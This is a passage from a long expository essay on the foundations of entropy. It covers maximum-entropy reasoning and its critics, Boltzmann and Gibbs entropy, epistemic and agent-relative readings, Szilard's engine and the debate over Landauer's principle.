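As M grows, (ln W)/M approaches the entropy of the frequencies mᵢ/M. The maximum-entropy frequencies can therefore arise in the most ways, and their advantage over other frequencies grows exponentially with M. For a thousand throws that average 4.5, sequences with the maximum-entropy frequencies outnumber those with the straight-line frequencies by tens of millions to one, although the two entropies differ by only 0.018 nats.

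A frequentist can accept this result, because it is a theorem about frequencies. Shalizi thinks it is the real reason the method works. If we repeatedly draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with the required average, nearly all the samples we keep will have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones. On this account, maximising entropy is a shortcut for an ordinary probability calculation, and it is reliable only where that calculation applies.

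Jaynes claimed that the maximum-entropy frequencies are by far the most likely if the stated information includes every constraint at work in the experiment. If the prediction keeps failing, there must be another constraint, and the failure is a clue to what it is. His example is the physics of 1900, when Gibbs's methods gave the wrong heat capacities and overestimated the entropies of real substances. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels.

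Even when no constraints are missing, the theorem describes only the throws that produced the average, while a gambler usually wants to know about the next one. A commenter on the forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out that if all sequences are equally likely, past throws carry no information about future ones. Someone who assumed this and learned that a thousand throws had averaged 4.5 would conclude that about 347 of them were sixes, but would still give the next throw a one-in-six chance of being a six.

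### Guarding against the worst case

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, justify the principle without axioms or long runs, and credit the original result to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster announces a probability qᵢ for each face of a die. If the die lands on face i, the forecaster's loss is −ln qᵢ, which is small if the forecast made that face likely and large if it didn't. An opponent may choose any die whose mean is 4.5.

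If the forecaster announces the maximum-entropy distribution, the payment is ln Z − λi. Its average depends on the die only through the mean, so it is ln Z − 4.5λ, or 1.614, whichever die the opponent picks. No other forecast guarantees an average payment this low. If the die really has the maximum-entropy distribution, every other forecast leads to a higher average payment, because announcing the true probabilities minimizes it. With the straight-line forecast, the average payment is 1.94 against the die that lands on one 30% of the time and on six 70%.

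So the principle gives the best worst-case guarantee to a forecaster who faces a logarithmic penalty. This penalty is natural in data compression, where −log₂ qᵢ is essentially the length of the code word for i, but it isn't natural everywhere. Grünwald and Dawid show that other penalties lead to other "entropies", and under a squared-error penalty the forecast with the best guarantee is the straight-line distribution. They don't take sides on whether anyone *should* maximise entropy, and they note that planning for the worst case has well-known problems.

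### The conflict with conditioning

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published the best-known objection in 1971. It starts from a rule of ordinary probability theory. A gambler's probabilities before hearing some news must equal the average of the probabilities the gambler might have afterward, weighted by how likely each possible piece of news is.

Suppose the gambler knows only that the die has six faces, and so gives each of them 1/6. The news will be the mean. If it is 4.5, the principle gives one and six a combined probability of 0.402, and three and four only 0.280. Something similar happens for every mean except 3.5. Writing x for e^λ, the difference between the two pairs is proportional to

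x + x⁶ − x³ − x⁴ = x(1 − x²)(1 − x³),

which is positive unless x = 1. No weighted average of such distributions can make the two pairs equal, as they must be if every face has probability 1/6. The only way out is to put all the weight on 3.5. The gambler, who knew nothing about the die beyond its number of faces, must have been certain all along that its mean was 3.5. Shimony, in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, states the conclusion for the average of an endless series of trials, and finds it just as unacceptable.

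Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, answered that there was no inconsistency and that the results agreed with Bayes's theorem. A clearer version of the defence is in *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*. "My expected value is 4.5" describes the gambler's distribution, not the die, so it isn't an event and one can't condition on it. When the new information is an event, such as "the factory has at least 40 orders for green widgets today", maximising entropy relative to one's earlier distribution gives the same answer as Bayes's theorem.

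This removes the formal contradiction, but people usually learn about events, such as some rolls averaging 4.5, rather than facts about their own expected values.

### From a measured average to a constraint

The usual way to apply the maximum-entropy principle is to take an average from data and require the distribution's expected value to equal it. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and examines alternatives. He shows that the choice of rule is crucial to whether the principle conflicts with conditioning.

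Small samples show the difficulty. If a die comes up four and then five, the average is 4.5, and the usual rule gives a six a probability of 0.347. It would give the same probability after 20,000 rolls with the same average. Shalizi adds that the expected value can itself be very unlikely. Some models of random networks have two typical kinds of outcome, with the expected value between them, so a model fitted this way would almost never produce the observed network.

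One answer is to include the uncertainty of the average in the calculation. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) does this and argues that the laws of probability require it, although Jaynes had dismissed the idea as ad hoc. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, treat information about expected values as an exact or approximate constraint on the prior. Either approach can distinguish an average over two rolls from an average over 20,000.

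A very long run of rolls fixes the average almost exactly, but the average alone doesn't determine the probability of each face. Someone who starts by treating every possible way of loading the die as equally probable, and then learns only that the run averaged 4.5, gets 0.062 for a one and 0.342 for a six from Bayes's theorem. The maximum-entropy principle gives 0.054 and 0.347, and someone convinced that all sequences are equally likely stays at 0.167 for both. The first two answers are close enough that the difference would rarely matter in practice, but the third is far from both. The answers differ only because of the assumptions made about the die before the rolls.

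### Judy Benjamin's radio message

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem in 1981 with a story about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin. Her map has a Red half and a Blue half, each with two equal areas, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the first Red area. Headquarters has told her nothing about Blue, so most people expect her probability for Blue to stay at 1/2. But maximising entropy under the new constraint raises it to 0.533.

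Any odds other than even would have raised her confidence that she was in Blue, so she could have predicted the increase before the message arrived. This is another form of the problem Friedman and Shimony found.

Defenders can point out that if the message had ruled out the second Red area, ordinary conditioning would have raised the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3, and nobody would have objected. A message that makes the second area merely unlikely should perhaps raise it part of the way. That is a fair point, but whether it applies depends on why headquarters sent the message, which the constraint doesn't include. If the officer would have sent the same words wherever she was, they give her no evidence about Blue, and Bayes's theorem leaves its probability at 1/2.

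### Continuous variables

Everything so far assumed a list of alternatives. Suppose instead that we know only that a cube's sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long. Maximising entropy over the side length gives a 1/2 chance that the sides are shorter than 1 centimetre. Maximising entropy over the volume, which is between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, gives a 1/8 chance of the same event.

Jaynes replaced the entropy of a continuous variable by

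H = −∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) is a reference measure that says how densely the underlying alternatives lie. The result no longer depends on whether one works with lengths or volumes, provided m changes along with them. But someone has to supply m, and when there are no constraints beyond the range, the maximum-entropy distribution is simply m itself, scaled to add up to one. Jaynes admitted that this was the old problem of how to represent complete ignorance.

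Jaynes's solution was to ask which changes to a problem would leave it the same. For example, two observers who know nothing about the rate r at which some event occurs might have watches that run at different speeds. Because they have the same knowledge, they should assign distributions of the same form, and only one proportional to 1/r qualifies. Under this distribution, a rate between 1 and 10 per second is as likely as one between 10 and 100. Jaynes conceded that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a distribution until one specifies the changes, and that specifying too few determines it only partly.

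Lists of alternatives have the same problem in a milder form. In an example from *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, one person records all six faces of a die and another records only "six" or "not six". With no further information, the first gives a six a probability of 1/6 and the second gives it 1/2. The result depends on how the outcomes were described before entropy was maximised. A reference distribution again corrects this, by accounting for the five faces that "not six" covers.

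### How much is left to choose

Once people agree on the alternatives, the reference distribution, the exact constraints and Shannon's formula, they have nothing left to choose, so they will get the same entropy unless someone makes an arithmetic mistake. In that sense, Jaynes was right that the same information must give the same entropy.

"Information" here has a narrower sense than the everyday one. Two people can know the same average from the same long run of rolls and still defend 0.054, 0.024, 0.062 or 0.167 as the probability of a one. With a mole of gas, unlike a die, some of these choices stop mattering. Fixing the energy exactly rather than only on average makes no measurable difference, because the quantities physicists want to predict typically vary by about one part in 10¹².

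## Entropy as a frequency or as a property of matter

The maximum-entropy principle treats probabilities as a description of somebody's information. Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, explain why this is both natural and odd in physics. People have often assumed that someone who knew the exact position and momentum of every particle would have no use for probabilities, which suggests that probabilities represent ignorance. Yet statistical mechanics works for steam engines and stars, whose behavior doesn't seem to depend on what anyone knows.

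The frequentist and physical readings are both attempts to define entropy without reference to an observer. Frequentists base it on how often events occur, while Boltzmann's followers assign each piece of matter its own entropy.

### Frequencies in which population?

Frequentists can get the probability of a microstate from a large collection of gas containers, which physicists call an ensemble. They can also watch a single container for a very long time and use the fraction of time the gas spends in each microstate. If a system is ergodic, averages over time agree with averages over the ensemble. Meacham, in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, notes that some physicists still support the time version, which goes back to the Ehrenfests. *On the statistical arrow of time* (2019) uses it to justify equal probabilities for the microstates of an isolated system.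 If the system spends equal time in each microstate, all of them have the same relative frequency.

Frequencies are attractive because people can be wrong about them. We had four defensible answers for the chance that a die averaging 4.5 lands on one. A frequentist would settle the matter by rolling the die 100,000 times and counting the ones, without needing a rule for turning ignorance into numbers. If two people agree on the variables and the population but give different entropies, at least one of them is wrong.

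Nobody can count the frequencies of microstates. Even dealing every possible order of a pack of cards once, at one order per second, would take about 2 × 10⁵⁰ times the age of the universe. So the frequentist has to talk about what *would* happen in an endless run, or count something coarser, such as the share of molecules at each speed. Meacham describes a more refined option, in the style of the philosopher David Lewis, in which probabilities are part of the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens in the world. These probabilities reflect actual frequencies but need not match them exactly.

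The other difficulty is deciding what to count. Goldstein and colleagues imagine an isolated room containing a battery-powered heater and a device that tosses a coin to decide whether to switch it on. Ten minutes later the air is either hot or as cool as before. With a one-kilowatt heater and an ordinary room, the hot air would have about 2,000 joules per kelvin more entropy than the cool air, ignoring the walls and the battery. In the population of all such rooms, half are hot and half are cool. Gibbs's formula, applied to this population, gives an entropy that no single room has, about 1,000 joules per kelvin above the cool value, plus a negligible k ln 2 for the coin.

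The example also counts against the epistemic reading, because someone who hasn't looked and gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 gets the same wrong number.

A frequentist can fix this by counting only the rooms where the heater came on. But they could keep narrowing the population, to rooms where the heater came on and a certain molecule is near the door, and so on, until every remaining room is in exactly the same microstate and the entropy is zero. This is the reference-class problem. A thing belongs to many populations, the frequencies differ between them, and frequencies alone don't determine which population to use.

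The problem is worse for an ant colony than for a room. Colonies grow and age, so there's little reason to expect a count over many colonies to agree with a count over the life of one.

For the room, an obvious place to stop is the set of all rooms with the same temperature and pressure. But that criterion is a list of macroscopic variables, and once we have the list, we can define an entropy for a single room without referring to the population.

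### The volume of a macrostate

Positions and velocities vary continuously, so the W in Boltzmann's S = k log W is a volume rather than a count. It is a volume in phase space, an imaginary space with six dimensions for each molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. One point there fixes the state of the entire gas. Macroscopic variables, each measured with limited precision, divide the space into regions, one for each macrostate. The entropy is k times the logarithm of the volume of the region containing the gas's point.

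The room with the coin therefore has either the higher or the lower entropy, whether or not anyone opens the door.

Goldstein and colleagues argue that this entropy also explains the second law, because the regions differ enormously in size. Microstates with all N molecules in the left half of a box take up one part in 2ᴺ of the positions available to them. For 100 molecules, that is about one part in 10³⁰. For a mole, 2ᴺ is a number with about 1.8 × 10²³ digits. The region for thermal equilibrium usually takes up more than 99.99% of the phase space available to a gas of given energy.

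The laws of mechanics carry any set of points to another set of the same volume (Liouville's theorem). When all the points in one region move, only a tiny minority can end up in smaller regions, because the smaller regions together usually have far less volume than the region where the points began. Entropy therefore stays the same or goes up for most microstates, but not all. For example, if we could reverse every velocity in a gas that had just spread out, it would return to its corner. Oscar Lanford proved a version of this claim about most microstates for a thin gas of hard spheres in the 1970s. His proof covers roughly the first fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions, though Goldstein and colleagues see no reason to think that the gas behaves differently after that.

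Quantum experiments give this reading some support. An isolated quantum system can be in a completely specified state, so that the quantum version of Gibbs's entropy is zero and stays zero. Its parts can still settle into thermal equilibrium, even though ignorance about the state of the whole system does not grow. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which this happened in a system with only six degrees of freedom.

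Boltzmann's definition still requires a choice of macrostates, and physics makes some choices much better than others, although it leaves several good ones. Suppose we sorted the microstates of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even. We would get two macrostates of equal volume in phase space, and the gas could spread from a corner through the whole box without any change in entropy. Nobody uses these macrostates, because knowing whether the number is odd or even gives us no information about pressure, temperature or anything else we measure.

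"Most microstates" also assumes that volume is the right measure of phase space, and under a different measure the exceptional points could be the majority. Volume is the natural choice because the motion preserves it, but that doesn't prove that real gases start at typical points. Meacham treats relative volumes as probabilities from the outset. So Boltzmann's entropy can be defined without probabilities, but it's less clear that the second law can be explained without them.

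The same reasoning also goes badly wrong about the past. Most of the microstates that fit a half-melted ice cube in a cup of hot water lead to lukewarm water in five minutes, as expected. But most of them also came from lukewarm water, so the reasoning wrongly implies that the water was lukewarm five minutes ago. As Meacham explains, the usual remedy is the Past Hypothesis, the claim that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. Defenders of Boltzmann's account generally welcome this additional physical assumption. Goldstein and colleagues complain that talk of knowledge draws attention away from how special the beginning of the universe must have been.

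### Boltzmann's other formula

Jaynes argued in 1965 that Boltzmann's entropy gives wrong values whenever the forces between molecules matter. His target was a quantity that Boltzmann called H, which uses w, the distribution of position and velocity for a single molecule:

H = N ∫ w ln w.

The entropy is −kH. Gibbs's version replaces w with the joint distribution of all the molecules and drops the factor N. Jaynes proved that Boltzmann's H never gives a lower entropy than Gibbs's, and that the two agree only when the molecules are statistically independent. In the same way, the coins taped together have 1 bit each when counted separately, for a total of 2, but the pair has only 1 bit because each coin's result determines the other's.

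Molecules that attract or repel each other aren't independent. Jaynes showed that Boltzmann's H gives the entropy a fluid would have at the same temperature and density if its molecules exerted no forces on each other.

The error can be large. When a mole of argon boils at 87 kelvin, its measured entropy rises by about 74 joules per kelvin. The atoms move just as fast, on average, in the vapour as in the liquid, so Boltzmann's H changes only because they have about 240 times as much room, which accounts for R ln 240, or about 46. The other 28 comes from forces between the atoms, which have two larger, opposing effects. Pulling the atoms apart takes energy, which adds about 66. But because the atoms attract each other, argon does much less work as it expands than an ideal gas would, and so takes in less heat, which subtracts about 38. The error grows in proportion to the amount of argon, so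 it doesn't become negligible in a large system.

None of this applies to the volume definition. k log W gives Boltzmann's H, apart from a constant, for one particular set of macrostates. Boltzmann defined these macrostates by dividing the possible positions and velocities of a single molecule into cells and counting the molecules in each cell. Goldstein and colleagues say that this works for thin gases but not in general, as boiling argon shows. If we add the total energy, including the energy of the forces between atoms, to the macroscopic variables, the volume also gives the right entropy for the liquid.

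Jaynes agreed, and in the same paper he derived S = k log W from Gibbs's formula, where W is the volume of the smallest region of phase space that contains 99% of Gibbs's probability. Using 50% instead would make no difference to the entropy per molecule in a large system. His paper is therefore a good argument against using H for liquids, but it doesn't undermine Boltzmann's idea that entropy measures the volume of a macrostate.

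### Milk in coffee

One objection to the epistemic reading of entropy is that physical processes don't depend on what anyone knows. In *Time and Chance* (2000), Albert asks how our ignorance of where the molecules are could help to make milk dissolve in coffee. Goldstein and colleagues ask the same sort of question about distant stars and about the time before there were people, when heat already flowed from hot to cold. Water also boiled a thousand years ago, when nobody knew that it had molecules. Shalizi's blog post *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!* (2004) has a version of the objection that he admits is unfair, in which water boils because he has become ignorant enough about its molecules.

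Few people, if any, believe that an observer's ignorance makes water boil. Defenders of the epistemic reading usually say the uncertainty belongs to an ideal observer who knows the relevant physics and reasons perfectly from the thermometer and pressure gauge. Goldstein and colleagues reply that this gives up the idea that entropy is subjective, because if there is a correct distribution to use, it hardly matters whether anyone believes it.

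Meacham gives a more careful form of the objection. Nearly all the microstates compatible with freshly poured milk lead to mixed milk, so mixing is overwhelmingly likely, and this likelihood is supposed to explain why the milk mixes. But if "likely" means only that a rational person with this evidence ought to expect mixing, the claim is about rationality. It would be just as true if the milk had stayed in a blob, so it's hard to see how it could explain the mixing.

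One response is that the epistemic reading does take account of facts about the milk, because what a rational person ought to expect depends on the evidence, including the fact that someone has just poured milk into the cup. Parker (2006), in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, goes further and denies that statistical mechanics has to explain the mixing. He thinks it is a theory of inference, so Albert is demanding an explanation that its defenders never agreed to provide. Likewise, he thinks that if we remember an unmelted ice cube, the best inference is that there was one, and we don't need a hypothesis about the early universe to justify it.

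Parker's position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the milk mixes in *every* cup. The milk in each cup mixes because of where its molecules were and how they moved, and in principle we could trace this cup by cup. That would still leave the general pattern unexplained, and so does a theory that is only about what we should expect. Boltzmann's volumes offer an explanation, if we accept that real cups start in typical microstates.

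One can also accept Albert's point and still leave a place for ignorance. A review of *Time and Chance* explains that even probabilities that seem to rest purely on indifference draw on experience, since we would soon drop any that made milk likely to unmix. Albert favours a view like Lewis's, on which the frequencies of actual events determine the objective probabilities. The reviewer complains that a newcomer might conclude that indifference has nothing to do with what we know.

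### An observer who keeps looking

Albert's objection is about observers who don't do anything. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (2004), Shalizi asks what happens if they keep taking measurements. He assumes that the laws of motion are reversible, so no two microstates ever merge into one; that the observer updates probabilities by Bayes's theorem; and that thermodynamic entropy is the observer's uncertainty about the microstate. From these assumptions he proves that entropy can't rise, on average, and will usually fall.

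A toy version has three fairly tossed coins on a turntable, under a cover with a small window that shows one coin at a time. The observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the coins, and looking through the window reduces this to 2. The turntable then brings the next coin to the window, which doesn't make the observer any less certain about the three. A second look leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and a third leaves none. The observer's entropy falls with each look even though the turntable's motion is reversible.

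A gas works in the same way. Between measurements, the laws of motion leave the observer's uncertainty unchanged. Each measurement, on average, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, though a noisy instrument can occasionally raise it. Shalizi remarks that "watching a pot closely enough will keep it from boiling".

Taking a measurement would lower the entropy only slightly on the epistemic reading. A good thermometer reading might provide 20 bits of information, while a mole of hydrogen at room temperature has an entropy of about 10²⁵ bits. The more serious problem is that the epistemic reading can miss a measured rise in entropy. When a mole of gas expands freely into twice the volume, its measured entropy rises by one bit per molecule, or 6 × 10²³ bits. But the epistemic entropy doesn't rise at all for an observer who remembers where the gas started and reasons correctly from the laws of motion.

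In 1965, Jaynes proved the second law by deriving the rise in entropy from maximum-entropy distributions. He started with a gas in equilibrium, described by the maximum-entropy distribution for its measured energy. If the gas then changes without exchanging heat with its surroundings, the distribution changes too, but its entropy doesn't. Once the gas has settled, we measure it again and find the maximum-entropy distribution for the new measurements alone. The old distribution, carried forward in time, also fits these measurements, so the new maximum entropy can't be lower than the old one.

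Shalizi objects that this throws away data. An observer who keeps the old measurement as well as the new one has fewer distributions to choose from, and ends up with an entropy no higher than at the start. Jaynes also cannot say that the past never matters, because he insisted on using it to explain spin echoes. In those experiments, a sample with no measurable magnetisation becomes strongly magnetised a little later because of something the experimenters did to it earlier, which cannot be inferred from its present magnetisation.

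Some defenders suggest that storing all these measurements in the observer's memory may produce more entropy than the gas loses. Shalizi answers that the entropy of the gas would still fall, and the gas is what we're trying to describe. Others suggest that the history is too complicated to use, so a sensible observer with limited time would ignore it. That may well be true, but then the entropy of a gas would depend on how fast the observer could compute.

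Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues, in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*, derive a second law that allows for updating. It replaces the observer's uncertainty with the cross entropy, which measures the average surprise of someone who kept the old probabilities when the updated ones were right. The change in cross entropy, plus a term for the average heat given off, can't be negative. This result applies to observers who learn, but it doesn't support the assumption that Shalizi criticizes, because cross entropy isn't the observer's uncertainty.

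Shalizi's own solution is to go back to defining thermodynamic entropy by the volume of a macrostate, rather than identifying it with anyone's uncertainty. He points out that one can do this and still think of probabilities as degrees of belief.

Jaynes was closer to this view than Shalizi allows. In his 1965 paper, he says that the final entropy measures all the ways the final macrostate could come about, not only the ways it could in this experiment. That is the uncertainty of someone who knows only the present macroscopic values, not of the experimenter, who remembers how the experiment began, and it stays the same whoever the observer is.

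His intuitive explanation of the second law doesn't depend on what anyone knows either. An experimenter who repeats an experiment gets a different initial microstate each time. If the result is to be the same every time, the final macrostate must contain every microstate that those initial microstates evolve into. Since the motion preserves phase-space volume, the final macrostate can't be smaller than the initial one. A frequentist could accept every step of this explanation, because it is about repeated experiments. So Shalizi's argument refutes the view that a gas's entropy is its observer's uncertainty, but it doesn't refute the view that entropy depends on which macroscopic variables we list, since that is a choice of description rather than a belief.

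### Information that rises and falls

Anta (2020) argues in *Paradojas epistémicas en la aproximación informacional a la física térmica* that informational physics contradicts itself. Jaynes identified entropy with Shannon's measure of information. The physicist Léon Brillouin identified information with *negative* entropy, the amount by which a system's entropy is below its equilibrium value. As a gas approaches equilibrium, information therefore increases according to Jaynes and decreases according to Brillouin.

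Shannon and Brillouin don't contradict each other, because they mean different things by "information". Shannon's quantity is what we would learn by finding out the microstate, while Brillouin's is what we already know about it. A player who has peeked at the top card of a shuffled pack knows 5.7 bits about the order and has 219.9 still to learn. If the dealer shuffles again, the player knows nothing about the order and has 225.6 bits to learn. Brillouin's quantity has fallen by 5.7 bits, and Shannon's has risen by the same amount.

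Anta anticipates this and says that the paradox survives because both quantities are supposed to tell us how the molecules are arranged. In his final version, the microstate is hardest to identify at equilibrium, while the distribution of positions and velocities is easiest to predict. But these claims are compatible too, just as someone can be sure that a coin is fair without knowing how it will land. We can know that a gas has spread evenly through a box, which is a fact about its molecules collectively, while knowing almost nothing about where each one is.

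His argument is stronger when he shows that people have confused the two meanings. Brillouin wrote that Shannon had defined entropy with the opposite sign to the one in thermodynamics, though Shannon's formula and Gibbs's both begin with a minus sign and give positive numbers for the cases we've looked at. A reader moving between books can easily lose track of whether more information means knowing more or having more to find out.

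Anta's larger complaint doesn't depend on the paradox. In his doctoral thesis, *Historical and Conceptual Foundations of Information Physics* (2021), he argues that informational concepts have not contributed significantly to what physicists can explain or predict about heat. Lairez grants that the informational and ordinary versions of the second law are two ways of stating the same thing. He still finds the informational version useful because it connects two fields and shortens the solutions to some old puzzles. Both could be right, since a restatement can be useful without predicting anything new.

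## Entropy relative to what an agent can do

In an encyclopaedia article of the late 1870s, Maxwell defined dissipated energy as energy that "we cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure", such as the confused motion of molecules that we call heat. He compared this confusion to that of a neatly written notebook, which looks confused to most people who can read, but not to its owner, who understands it, or to someone who can't read. Similarly, the idea of dissipated energy would not occur to a being that could make no use of any energy, or to one that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment. It occurs to people because they can control some forms of energy but not others.

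Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ*, quotes the passage as an early statement of the view that thermodynamics is about what we can do to things. But Maxwell's two comparisons concern different abilities, since reading a notebook takes understanding, while seizing a molecule also takes a suitable tool.

### One molecule, one bit

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard described an engine in 1929 that needs both abilities. A box of volume V contains a single molecule, and its walls are at temperature T. Someone slides a partition into the middle, finds out which side the molecule is on, and attaches a weight so that the molecule has to lift it by pushing the partition towards the empty side. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so the work is

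W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2,

with v going from V/2 to V. The energy comes from the heat of the walls. At 300 kelvin it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by less than the width of a proton. A mole of these engines would deliver 1.7 kilojoules, as much as the whifnium piston did.

One bit of information about the molecule therefore yields at most kT ln 2 of work. Suppose the detector is right only nine times in ten. The mutual information between its record and the molecule's side is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The best policy is to stop the partition when the side recorded as holding the molecule makes up nine-tenths of the box. If the record is right, the molecule expands from half the box to nine-tenths of it and does 0.59kT of work. If the record is wrong, the engine must do 1.61kT of work to compress the molecule from half the box into one-tenth. The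 average work extracted is 0.9 × 0.59kT − 0.1 × 1.61kT, or about 0.37kT, which is 0.53 times kT ln 2.

Suppose the detector then breaks without the operator knowing, so that its record is no better than a coin toss. The operator still assigns an entropy of 0.47 bits to the molecule's side after reading the record, but the engine now loses 0.51kT per cycle on average. A detector that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one once somebody swaps two wires to reverse its output. The work depends on how strongly the record is correlated with the molecule's side, which a bystander could check by tallying many cycles, and on whether the engine responds to the record correctly.

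### Paying for the record

Szilard's engine would violate the second law if it could run forever on heat from a single source. Wallace (2014), in *Thermodynamics as Control Theory*, suggests drawing a box around the engine and everything that controls it, including whatever does the measuring and deciding. If measurement and computation are physical processes, the contents of the box are just another machine, subject to the usual limits, so something inside must be running out. In the standard account it is blank memory, since each cycle records a "left" or a "right", and a thousand-bit memory is full after a thousand cycles.

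The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that resetting memory releases a minimum amount of heat. Landauer's principle puts this minimum at an average of kT ln 2 for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

In *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy*, del Rio and colleagues show how to reset a bit at this minimum cost, using a particle whose spin points up or down. Both directions have the same energy at first. With the particle in contact with a heat bath, one slowly strengthens a magnetic field, which raises the energy E of "up". The particle is up with probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), and raising that level costs work only when the particle is in it. The average total is

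∫ dE/(1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2,

with E going from zero to infinity. By then the particle is certain to be down, and one can isolate it and turn off the field for free. The reset uses up exactly the work that a perfect Szilard engine produces in one cycle.

Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, thinks that gathering information is irrelevant here. A memory known to be blank is in effect an object at absolute zero, so an ordinary heat engine running between the warm gas and the cold memory could produce at least as much work.

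### Norton's objections

The philosopher John Norton has spent two decades disputing the proofs of Landauer's principle. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he says that they usually rest on one of two mistakes, either assuming that erasing data must compress the memory's phase space or treating our uncertainty about random data as thermodynamic entropy.

Comparing two boxes shows why the second assumption is doubtful. In the first, a molecule moves freely through the whole box. In the second, a partition keeps the molecule on one side, but nobody knows which. The chance of finding the molecule on the left is a half in both boxes, but the molecule moves between the two sides only in the first. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, calls the first kind of probability dynamic and the second static, and accuses defenders of the principle of conflating them.

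Norton considers the neglect of fluctuations more serious. Anything light enough to respond to a single molecule also jitters by itself, so making each step of a process finish reliably takes work. Norton concludes that the minimum work a process requires depends on how many steps it has, whether or not it erases anything.

Myrvold grants that the literature on the principle is "a bit of a mess", but his proof in *Shakin’ All Over* (2020) doesn't neglect fluctuations. Norton and Myrvold have since written a joint note explaining that their analyses are compatible. They are compatible because Myrvold proves a lower limit on dissipation, while Norton argues that real molecular processes always dissipate far more than that.

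In 2019 the magazine *Inference* published a reply to Norton in which physicists argued that if erasure dissipated no heat, Szilard's engine could break the second law. That should persuade anyone who already trusts the second law, but because the argument assumes the law, one can't then use Landauer's principle to defend the law against the engine. The physicists also appealed to experiments.

Yonggyu Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer published one of the most precise of these experiments in 2014. They tracked a microscopic bead in water with a camera and used electric forces to push it as though it were in a landscape with two valleys, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the hill between the valleys, tilted the landscape until the bead was in the chosen valley, and raised the hill again. The slower they went, the less work it took on average. Extrapolating to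 an infinitely slow cycle gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT. Similar manipulations that erased nothing could be done with almost no work. These figures include only the work done on the bead, and the camera and computer used vastly more energy. So the experiment supports the limit, but it doesn't answer Norton's point about how much energy the whole process uses.

### Three prices for the same reset

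Two agents can face different costs for resetting the same object. In the example from del Rio and colleagues, Alice knows that a particle's spin is up, so she can flip it to down for free. Bob has no record of the spin and has to pay kT ln 2. In general, an agent with memory O can reset a system S for

W(S|O) = H(S|O) kT ln 2.

*Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) likewise ties the work needed to reset a system to the entropy that remains given the agent's memory. To reset a thousand particles pointing up or down at random, Bob needs about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Alice, who has a list of their directions, needs no energy until she has to wipe the list.

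Del Rio and colleagues add a third agent, Quasimodo, who can do better than Alice. His memory contains a particle that is entangled with the one he wants to reset. In quantum mechanics, the state of such a pair can be completely known even though each particle is completely random. The pair's entropy is 0 bits and the memory particle's is 1, so the entropy of the other particle given the memory is 0 − 1, or −1 bit. Quasimodo extracts 2kT ln 2 of work from the pair, which leaves both particles random, then uses kT ln 2 of it for the reset. His net gain is kT ln 2, but he can do this only once because the process destroys the entanglement.

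Alice saves money only if her list is correct. If it isn't, her flips will leave some of the particles pointing up. She also needs equipment that can act on one particle at a time. If her magnet turned all thousand at once, she could pay about as much as Bob even with a perfect list. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015) likewise notes that Quasimodo's trick in practice requires knowing the entangled state, having access to it, and carefully controlling both parts. The formula above assumes that agents can carry out any operation needed to use their records. *Second laws under control restrictions* (2014) shows that an agent with less control can't always extract all the work that would otherwise be available.

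### A definition with the tools built in

Myrvold makes the agent's means part of the definition of entropy. Choose a set M of manipulations, such as moving pistons and connecting heat baths. For each way of getting from state a to state b using M, add up the heat Q that the system takes in from each bath, divided by that bath's temperature T. Then

S_M(a→b) = the least upper bound of Σ Q/T,

which is the smallest number that none of these sums exceeds. When a mole of gas doubles its volume, pulling out a partition gives a sum of zero. A piston that moves quickly gives more, and slower ones approach R ln 2, or 5.8 joules per kelvin. If every state can be reached from every other in a way that can be undone without loss, each state has an entropy of its own, and S_M is the difference between two of them. This reproduces the textbook theory.

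Two people with different sets M can assign different entropies to the same pair of physical states, and both can be right. Myrvold denies that this makes entropy subjective, because we choose which variables to manipulate but physics determines how the system responds. The manipulations don't have to be ones that people can perform. Climate scientists treat volcanic emissions as an adjustable variable in their models, though nobody can control eruptions.

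On this definition, entropy depends more on what people can do than on what they can see. Suppose two gases have different colours, but none of the operations in M affects them differently. Their entropy doesn't rise when they visibly mix, because nobody has lost a chance to get work from them. The two kinds of argon are the opposite case, since they look the same but a whifnium piston can separate them.

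The definition also explains why the entropy of mixing jumps to zero when two gases become identical. Myrvold compares this jump to immortal ants crawling towards a hill one metre high. An ant that crawls, however slowly, will eventually reach the top, but an ant that doesn't move will never gain height. Likewise, two very similar gases may take a very long time to separate, but the least upper bound includes processes of any length.

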